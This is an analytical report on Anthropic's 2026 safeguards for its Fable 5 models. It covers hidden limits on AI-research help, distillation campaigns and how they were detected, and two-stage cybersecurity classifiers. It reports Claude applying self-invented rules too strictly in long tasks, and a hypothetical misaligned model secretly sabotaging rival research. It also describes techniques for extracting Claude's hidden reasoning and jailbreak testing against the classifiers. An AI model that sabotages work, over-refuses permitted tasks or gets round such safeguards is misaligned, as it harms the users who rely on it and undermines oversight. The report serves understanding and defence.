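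Anthropic has disclosed little about where the limit falls. The system card and the support page both describe the safeguard's target by topic and give no threshold for compute, model size or number of processors. The classifiers that make the decision read files as well as messages, so they could take account of a parameter count in a settings file that the agent opens, but whether they do is unknown. The estimate of how many organisations the hidden limits would affect shows that Anthropic can count flags by customer, but not that a customer's identity influences a flag. For cybersecurity, Anthropic describes a fast check of the model's activations followed by a second model that examines suspicious traffic, but it does not say whether the frontier LLM safeguard works the same way.

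### Who would build what with the help

Anthropic's main concern is that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks to Anthropic's own but have weaker safeguards. It raised this concern in a February 2026 risk report, and says it is unsure how serious the danger is. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit also affects developers who would ignore the terms.

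Anthropic gives another argument for the limits in its assessment of alignment risk, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. A model with such aims could secretly undermine research at another frontier developer. Anthropic thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have such aims, but if the limits give rival developers less reason to use it for important research, there will also be fewer opportunities for harm. This argument was in tension with the original safeguard, which made the model deliberately give worse help with some of the same research.

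The limit slows developers only to the extent that Fable 5 would help them more than Opus 4.8, which they can still use when blocked. Anthropic's internal measures in June showed a meaningful acceleration of its own work, mostly in well-defined engineering tasks, but well short of a doubling in the overall pace of progress. A large rival with a strong model of its own loses little, while smaller companies, universities and open-model projects lose more. Some of them may be the less careful developers that Anthropic has in mind, but others want to study LLMs or make them available to the public.

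Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said the policy would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Ball thought the policy strengthened the case that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. These are serious objections to a rule that a company writes, enforces and benefits from. Even if Anthropic sincerely believes that the limit reduces risk, competitors cannot check whether it based the limit on risk or on its commercial interests.

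Anthropic has since placed some limits on itself. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he also called for laws to limit the use of AI models to develop more capable ones. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, a Russian news report, describes an experimental rule that bars Anthropic from using a new frontier model for research on more powerful models, except safety research, during the first 14 days after training. The rule partly addresses Howard's complaint, because it applies the same concern to Anthropic's own staff. But they wait two weeks, while the limit applies to other developers for as long as Anthropic keeps it.

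Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an effort at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. In principle it shouldn't, since a program that searches brain scans for signs of disease is not a frontier language model. Anthropic says the safeguard doesn't affect the vast majority of AI research. His worry is more plausible for a medical project that trains its own large model on many machines, because this requires the same infrastructure as training a language model, and a classifier could easily mistake it for language model development.

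### AI safety research near the boundary

Safety researchers have a similar problem. To find out whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a model safer, a researcher has to prepare two datasets, train a model on each and compare the models. This means building a pretraining pipeline, which was Anthropic's first example of restricted work in June. Other researchers train models with deliberate flaws to see whether their tests can detect the flaws, or study models' activations during training. Such projects are usually small by frontier standards, but their code has much in common with a frontier developer's.

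Anthropic measured how often its models refuse legitimate work of this sort by giving them single requests for help with code, each with a clear application to AI safety. Mythos 5 refused less often than any model Anthropic had tested before. Fable 5, with its additional safeguards, refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than all the older models.

The result is encouraging for a researcher who explains the purpose and asks for one piece of code. It is weaker evidence about long sessions with a coding agent, where the classifiers also read the project's files and the purpose may not be stated near the training code. If a researcher asks only for a faster way to exchange data between processors, the request looks the same as one from any other engineer.

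A refusal count also misses the harm that worried people most in June. If a hidden limit makes the model write slower code without refusing, the test would record a success. Anthropic's list of changes to the system card on 11 June includes the descriptions of the safeguard but no change to this test, so the published result seems to date from when the limits were hidden. A better test would compare the quality of the code that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 write for the same safety projects, and count visible fallbacks separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has no section on refusals of safety research.

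### Telling users or keeping the limit hidden

In its statement, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the limits to release Fable 5 quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard because they learn something about what it detects from every notice. The safeguard therefore has to withstand determined attempts to get around it, and making it strong enough takes time. People learn less from a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and expect very few false positives.

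Hiding the limits has a real advantage. A visible classifier usually needs a safety margin to withstand probing, so the provider deliberately sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless. Honest developers whose requests fall within that margin get a worse answer. If Anthropic had kept the limits hidden, fewer of them might have been affected.

However, each mistake would have done more harm. A researcher might ask Fable 5 to implement a new way of dividing a model among processors. If the limited model wrote code that ran but was slow, she might conclude that the idea was bad and give it up. With a visible fallback, she would know that a weaker model had written the code, so she could try another tool or write the important part herself, and she would avoid publishing a false result.

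Suppose, with invented figures, that a hidden limit wrongly affects 50 requests in a million and a visible one 500. The visible limit is still better for honest users if a known fallback harms them less than a tenth as much as an unnoticed bad answer. For a quick question, the two might do about the same harm. In research that takes weeks, the unnoticed answer could easily do a hundred times more. Hidden limits also harm the users behind the other 999,950 requests, because anyone who gets a poor answer on a related subject has to wonder whether it was deliberate.

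Visible limits also help Anthropic correct its mistakes. It asks users to report blocks that seem wrong and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. If the limits had been hidden, users wouldn't have known what to report, and Anthropic would have had to find its errors by reviewing traffic itself. Users can also count visible fallbacks and compare results, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice if the limits spread to more subjects.

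The secrecy was incomplete because Anthropic described the policy in a public document. Rival developers therefore knew that Fable 5 might give weakened answers on this kind of work, though not which answers were affected. Honest researchers had the same uncertainty and usually fewer ways to resolve it, since a well-funded competitor can check important code against the work of its own engineers and other models.

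Attackers learn something from a visible block, which may justify saying less about why a request failed on some subjects. But Anthropic used visible fallbacks from the start for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attacker could do much more immediate harm. It accepted the risk of probing there, so the only apparent reason for more secrecy around frontier LLM development is that the company wanted to launch before a robust classifier was ready.

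### The accusations of November 2026

The hidden limits lasted two days but affected how people saw Claude more than five months later. In late November, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. The complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who also had a contract with Anthropic, claimed that Claude tried to ruin AI research at every stage. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his own work from reaching Claude.

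Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, denied that the company trained Claude to do this. He told Schirano that Anthropic did not lower the quality of answers about AI research while the model was running, but acknowledged that it had done so for the first two days after Fable 5's launch. He attributed the behaviour that users described to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too strictly to rules it made up during a long task. The same behaviour occurred in Anthropic's own work and with Claude Opus 5.5, which has no special limits on AI research.

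The complaints are weak evidence of sabotage. Some relied on Claude's admissions when users confronted it, and Drew Breunig, another start-up founder, pointed out that chatbots nearly always apologise, even for correct decisions. One complaint, from Jake Kozloski, who runs an AI matchmaking company, had nothing to do with language models. He objected that Claude had blocked an engineer's attempt to match people by ethnicity and skin colour. Claude may well have been applying a rule too strictly, as Arbus suggested, and some people would say it was right to block the attempt.

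Breunig nevertheless thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI. Outdated information made matters worse. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden limits from June as if they still applied. Arbus complained that some of the criticism was based on an old description of Fable 5.

The newer Fable 5.2 does have limits on AI research, which Arbus described as a restriction of the model's abilities, not secret sabotage. Soha's account suggests that Anthropic introduced them during training. If so, they work differently from both versions of the June safeguard, because a model that never learned to do a task well gives everyone the same mediocre answer, with no flag that could trigger a notice or a fallback. Anthropic can disclose that such a limit exists, but a user who gets a poor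 answer still would not know whether the limit or an ordinary mistake caused it. Safety researchers would lose the same abilities as rival developers. To restore those abilities, Anthropic would have to give the researchers a different model, since correcting a classifier or verifying their identities would not help.

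## Distillation campaigns and ordinary synthetic-data work

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, and an AI company that wants to copy a rival's model follows the same steps as an engineer doing ordinary work. For example, a hospital might want a small language model that turns plain questions, such as how many patients waited more than four hours last week, into database queries. The model has to run on the hospital's own computers because patient data must not leave the building. Writing thousands of training examples by hand would take too long, so an engineer has a larger model write them and trains the small model on its answers.

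### From prompts to a trained model

The engineer first writes prompts, perhaps 10,000 questions that together cover every table in the database. A script sends each question to the larger model, the teacher, and saves the query it returns. The engineer then filters the answers, for example by running every query on a copy of the database and discarding those that fail. Finally, the engineer trains the small model, the student, on the remaining pairs of questions and queries.

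As in other language-model training, the student predicts each next token, here of the teacher's answer, and the program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gave to that token. A token to which the student gave a probability of 25% adds 1.39 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.11. After enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would. The same program would work just as well if the hospital's staff had written the queries, so the code doesn't reveal where the answers came from.

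A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts against a rubric, for use in a form of reinforcement learning that favours high-scoring attempts. Or it can supply reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. These are especially valuable because the student can learn how to break a problem down as well as what the answer is.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Many programmers also carry out the first three steps without training anything. A bank may use a model to invent thousands of customers for testing its payment software, and a shop may use one to grade its chatbot's replies. A coding agent would write much the same script for the bank, the shop and the hospital: a loop that sends prompts and saves the answers. Lack of permission is the main thing that makes distillation illicit. The hospital's query writer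 hardly counts as a competing model under Anthropic's terms, but a general assistant would.

### The accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

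| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |

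Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence. It relied on network addresses, metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. But it did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check these matches. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the announcement.

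The totals are weaker evidence than they seem. They average about 700 exchanges per account, which a developer could reach in a few days with a coding agent that calls the model at every step. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a modest number for a research group, which could produce as many by running ten benchmarks of 1,500 questions ten times each. The case against DeepSeek therefore depends on what the requests contained and who sent them.

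### Signals and their innocent look-alikes

Anthropic's example of a typical prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Someone running a benchmark or a bank generating fictional customer records also sends thousands of similar prompts about one skill.

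Simple requests for reasoning are just as ambiguous. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A tutoring app might make the same request to explain algebra, and a programmer may make it before trusting a bug fix. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader looks like the shop's chatbot test.

Some later techniques have fewer innocent explanations. Claude returns a reference to its full reasoning, and software can send that reference back to continue the work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. A security researcher might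 run such a test, but a hospital or bank would have no reason to.

The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load. A company with 300 employees on Claude will look similar if it pays with one card, connects from one office network and starts its automated tests at midnight. But its accounts openly belong to one organisation, while the distillers used false identities. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, added further signs. One is new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, though a start-up that has just moved its product from another provider would do that too.

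When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A fast switch is weak evidence of distillation on its own, because benchmark groups test new models on the first day and many ordinary customers switch quickly. Timing was more useful for identifying who ran the campaign, because Anthropic found that it matched MiniMax's public product plans.

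### Why ten thousand prompts show more than one

As a made-up example, suppose one ordinary request in 100,000 resembles the data analyst prompt. A million requests from 300 apparently unconnected accounts should then contain about ten. If the provider finds 10,000, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, and one program or organisation is probably behind most of them. As with task splitting, the provider can see this evidence only by looking at the requests together.

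Even 10,000 matching prompts are not enough to establish the purpose, because a company that sells a data analysis tool may put the same instructions before every customer's question. Its traffic would usually rise and fall with the working day, and its questions would cover some topics more than others, depending on what customers needed. Someone collecting training data is more likely to cover a skill evenly and send requests at full speed day and night. A benchmark run can look like that too, but it normally ends after a fixed set of questions, and the people running it can name the benchmark.

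Distillers can weaken this evidence by mixing their requests with other people's. They often reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. Anthropic found one service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Suppose a proxy spreads the 10,000 suspicious prompts in the invented example over 20,000 accounts and adds 19 million ordinary requests. The average account would send half a suspicious prompt and 950 ordinary ones, so checking accounts one by one would find nothing.

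The prompts would still be 50 times as common in the pool as in ordinary traffic, but the provider can see this only if it knows which accounts belong together. Payment and network data become more important than the prompts, and acting on that data affects everyone in the pool. Some of those people have broken Anthropic's regional rules without distilling anything. The pools also contain credentials stolen from legitimate companies, which could lose access if Anthropic disabled those credentials.

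### Real programming work inside a campaign

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, and some of these campaigns used genuine customer requests. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. DeepSeek allegedly selected customers who were using its models in coding tools such as Claude Code and relayed some of their work to Claude.

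One of Moonshot's customers was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company. A classifier reading the engineer's requests could not have recognised distillation, because they were ordinary programming requests. The misuse was in what Moonshot did with the answers. Moonshot also exposed the engineer's code, and working login credentials from several large companies, to an American provider the engineer had not chosen. If Anthropic had blocked the requests, the engineer would have lost access without knowing why.

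Other companies may not need to send Claude any prompts. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from people using the model through other apps. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that such purchases are hard to stop because the original users had legitimate accounts. But SenseTime did use Claude to write its distillation software and to run and monitor the training. A provider might have noticed this work in a coding session, though the hospital's engineer could ask for the same help.

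The largest campaign, by Anthropic's count, was Alibaba's. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic told two American senators about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September figure is over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added. Alibaba had not responded to a June request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

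### What OpenAI, Google and the American government add

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of using its models' data in January 2025. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter that OpenAI sent to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies were using outside routing services to get around access limits, and that they had moved from collecting reasoning traces to longer processes that combined synthetic data, data cleaning and training on preferences. Google published its own account of such attacks in 2026, and the three American companies have since agreed to share information about them.

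In their advisory, the American agencies accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, of running campaigns since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), an article from a Hong Kong technology site, reports that Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called the charges groundless and stigmatising.

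These accounts make it more likely that large-scale distillation took place, since several companies describe similar methods. But the accounts aren't fully independent, because the accusers compete with the accused and share evidence with each other. The advisory also has at least one doubtful detail. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. A later update to one of the DeepSeek models might explain this, though the agencies don't mention one.

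### Objections to the accusations

Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's September definition requires a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. This clearly covers a campaign run through thousands of false accounts, but not a university group that openly trains a small chatbot on 5,000 of Claude's answers, even if the group breaks Anthropic's terms. Anthropic states no threshold for "industrial-scale" and applied the term to campaigns of both 150,000 and 13 million exchanges.

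American developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi's weights are public, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to use it. The example shows that training on a competitor's outputs is not in itself unusual, but it does little to excuse fraud.

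Critics also accuse American companies more broadly of hypocrisy, because those companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for more than $3 billion over song lyrics, and Anthropic argues that its copying was fair use. The publishers' complaint makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that learning from someone else's work without permission is wrong in general, though it is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek or MiniMax used false accounts.

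The timing also raised suspicion. Anthropic published its February account during a debate over American limits on chip exports to China, and used it to argue for those limits. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported them. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip rules, in the letter that reached the senators just before a Banking Committee hearing. Three months before Anthropic named SenseTime itself, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, said in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

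Anthropic's interest in the chip debate is a reason to seek outside verification of its evidence rather than dismiss it. Its argument about chips is weaker than its evidence about accounts. Anthropic says that distillers need advanced chips to work at scale, so the campaigns strengthen the case for export limits. But the teacher model, the most capable one in the process, runs on American servers. If distillation saves as much time and computing power as Anthropic says, it also lets a company make progress with fewer chips of its own. This seems to support tighter control of accounts at least as strongly as tighter control of chips.

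### Defences and who pays for their errors

Some defences don't require a judgement about the user. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. Changing certain earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so API accounts opened since 31 August can't do this with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that some software built on Claude needed adjusting as a result. Honest developers also have to make these adjustments, but the work is small and doesn't involve accusing them of misuse.

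Anthropic also blocks suspicious requests with a two-stage classifier and bans accounts it links to a campaign, sometimes within two hours of the campaign's start. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%. Nobody outside the company has audited this estimate. It covers only Anthropic's platform, so it can't show whether distillers moved to other providers.

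The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the false positive rate as less than 0.1%. At that rate, most flags for rare misuse would be wrong, but distillation can be common during a campaign. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Suppose Anthropic handled a billion requests that day (an invented figure) and its classifier caught 90% of Alibaba's requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 2.7 million requests correctly and about 1 million wrongly, for a precision of 73%. If distillation traffic then fell by 99%, the classifier would still make about a million errors a day, but its precision would drop below 3%. So even if the classifier is precise enough for automatic blocking during a campaign, it may not be afterwards.

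Innocent customers can lose money as well as time. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so a benchmark group that triggers the classifier by asking for detailed reasoning would pay for answers it never received. Fraudsters often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and the tighter checks on these also burden students and new companies. Anthropic loses revenue too, since it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

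The American agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. As with Fable 5's hidden limits, innocent users wouldn't know, so a benchmark group might publish scores based on deliberately altered answers. The agencies report that distillers have sophisticated ways to check answers for such countermeasures, which a small research group probably lacks.

Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and collected AI models' solutions before it released GLM-5.3. Zhipu first tried Fable 5, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to a model from another American company and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because they judged that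 both had weaker safeguards.

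## Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers and the cost of a wide safety margin

The cybersecurity safeguards that spoiled Zhipu's results also interrupt honest programmers. The Hacker News (2026) describes the cybersecurity classifier as the broad one among Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic designed it to block exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) and the steps around them, such as surveying a network, looking for weaknesses and moving from one machine to the next. Administrators and testers take the same steps on their own systems. Anthropic changed what the classifier blocks several times between June and September 2026, and each change affected which honest users it stopped.

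### One probe for all traffic and a second model for some of it

A probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activations, screens everything that passes through Fable 5. When a model works on breaking into a server, its activations differ from those for a recipe, and a probe can learn the difference from labelled examples. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

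where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is an equally long list of learned weights, and *b* is a constant. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and flags the exchange if the score is above a threshold. Claude has to calculate the activations anyway to answer the user, so the probe adds very little work. Anthropic uses linear probes to monitor traffic, though the one that helps to block requests may be more elaborate.

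The probe passes the exchanges it flags to a second model, an LLM trained as a classifier. In the design Anthropic describes, the results from both models together determine whether to block the conversation. This can preserve information that would be lost if the decision depended on the second model alone. If the LLM classifier's result is borderline, the conversation could be blocked when the probe's score is very high and allowed when it is barely above the threshold.

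In June, Anthropic wrote that the probe flags suspicious traffic, but in September, for Fable 5.1, it wrote that the probe flags traffic related to cybersecurity. If the new wording is exact, the probe mostly detects the topic, and the second model has to do nearly all the sorting of attackers from defenders.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges and added versions that imitated the jailbreaks it was most concerned about. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Automated attackers then generated new attempts, which Anthropic added to the data in repeated rounds. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. An agent that works for hours can carry out much of an attack, which helps an attacker far more than one answer about a heap overflow.

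This emphasis suits coding agents, but a long legitimate session also gives the classifiers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each turn (one step by the model) has a 0.01% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the turns are independent. A session of 10 turns then has a 0.1% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a session of 300 turns has a 3% chance. Real turns are not independent, since someone configuring a firewall may trigger the classifiers repeatedly while someone building an online shop may never trigger them.

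### What the second stage does to precision

The invented example of a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, shows why a second stage is worthwhile. Suppose the probe performs like the single classifier in that example, catching 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flagging 1% of the legitimate ones, and the second model then keeps 95% of the flags on harmful sessions but only 5% of those on legitimate ones.

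| | Harmful sessions | Legitimate sessions | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | about 90 | about 500 | about 15% |

A flag from the probe multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 95, as before, and a flag from the second model multiplies them by another 19 (95% divided by 5%). With the second model, the provider misses about five more attacks. The second model adds little computation because it reads only about 1% of sessions. Even if each reading took half as much computation as the original session, the total would rise by only about 0.5%.

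Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that the two models' errors are independent. Legitimate sessions that fool the probe must be no more likely than other legitimate sessions to fool the second model, and harmful sessions that the probe catches must be no easier or harder than other harmful sessions for the second model to recognise. The first condition is doubtful because wrong flags tend to cluster on legitimate work that resembles an attack, which can also mislead an LLM. If the second model kept 30% of the legitimate flags instead of 5%, about 3,000 would remain and precision would be about 3%.

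### 407 flags in 410 attempts

Anthropic tested the safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark by Lee and Brumley that measures how far a model gets in turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Its 41 vulnerabilities come from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. The model made five attempts at each vulnerability in each of two settings, for a total of 410 episodes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns.

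This is good evidence that the safeguards recognise sustained, undisguised exploit development. It doesn't measure false positives, because every episode was an attempt to build an exploit. A classifier that flagged every session would have scored 410 out of 410. The result also doesn't show whether the safeguards can tell criminals from the researchers whom browser makers pay to find such flaws, since both would do the same work on V8.

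The average of 27 turns is harder to judge. It is early in a budget of 300, but an agent can do a lot in 27 turns, and the average doesn't show how complete each exploit was when it was flagged. Some delay is probably unavoidable. 10a Labs, one of the outside companies that tested the safeguards, spent about 20 hours trying to get a model to create ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted not only to risky words but also to the pattern of an operation, once enough pieces had appeared together. Waiting for the pattern interrupts fewer legitimate sessions but gives an attacker more time.

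Real attackers would also disguise their work, which didn't happen in the ExploitBench episodes. In a public competition, people made roughly 100,000 attempts to get past nearly identical safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8. Two succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked across most tasks. The competitors could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point after a block, as a determined attacker might. Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to reliably complete a long task.

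Another of the testing companies, ALICE, couldn't complete any of the harmful tasks, but it found that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. When the same request passes one day and fails the next, attackers lose little because they expect to retry, but administrators who rely on a coding agent for routine security checks have trouble planning their work.

### Why Anthropic blocks requests that are probably harmless

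A classifier produces a score, and the provider has to choose the score at which it blocks. Suppose the score has been converted into *p*, the probability that a request is harmful. Let *M* be the cost of answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of *pM*, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore better when

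*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If answering a harmful request is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If a more capable model makes answering a harmful request 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The stronger model's classifier therefore also blocks requests with a 0.1% to 1% chance of being harmful, even though each is at least 99% likely to be harmless. Requests like these make up the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives similar reasons for the margin, without a formula.

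The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifiers block a wide range of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, a jailbreak that gets slightly past them will usually unlock something harmless, whereas it could unlock something harmful if they blocked only dangerous requests.

Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any previous launch. It expected the additional false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. According to the system card, Anthropic prioritized coverage and robustness in order to launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards. In effect, early users with harmless requests near the boundary faced more false positives so that everyone could have access sooner.

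After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
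| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, reverse-engineering malware, analysing logs | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

The port scanner falls into the low-risk category when it scans publicly accessible systems, so Fable 5 may block it even though Anthropic regards such work as mostly defensive. Penetration testing falls into the high-risk category. Anthropic acknowledges that only context distinguishes a legitimate test from an attack, especially who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. The classifier can't verify either, so it blocks authorised testers as well as attackers. Anthropic's verification programme is partly for these testers.

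A blocked user can still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so how much a block withholds depends on the task. In a test of building exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The scores were much closer on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description: 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. Blocking exploit development therefore deprives an attacker of a lot of help, while blocking tasks like those in CyberGym deprives an attacker of little and mostly inconveniences everyone else.

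In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request falls back automatically. A company that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal with a reason unless it has set up a fallback, so a wrong flag might stop an overnight program until morning.

### From the Opus 4.7 complaints to the July redeployment

Users had complained about Anthropic's classifiers before Fable 5 existed. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, they posted more than 30 reports that month on Claude Code's GitHub page about blocks on seemingly harmless material. *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, SC Media's summary of coverage by The Register, lists blocks on prompts in Russian, teaching material for cybersecurity labs and research on the structure of biological molecules. Some people with an approved exemption for security work found that the API didn't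 recognise it.

Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes one such block, which occurred when he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git hooks. Git is the program most developers use to track changes to their code, and a hook is a script that Git runs automatically at a certain moment, such as before it saves a change. Developers use hooks to run tests, but attackers can also use them to run malicious code without the developer noticing, which may be why the classifier blocked the request. In the error message, Anthropic invited him to apply for verification and suggested an older model if the refusals continued. Helton also got Opus 4.7 to write ransomware after Anthropic had verified him for other security work, so in his case the safeguards blocked a harmless request and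 allowed a harmful one.

Thirty reports can't establish an error rate. Anthropic handles an enormous number of sessions, most people who are wrongly blocked don't report it, and some who do may be mistaken about the reason. The complaints are more useful for showing where errors occur. If the classifier did block a prompt because it was in Russian, that suggests it had learned to associate the language with attackers, and it would block people who had done nothing unusual.

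Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a wider safety margin. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had warned months earlier that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical software. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

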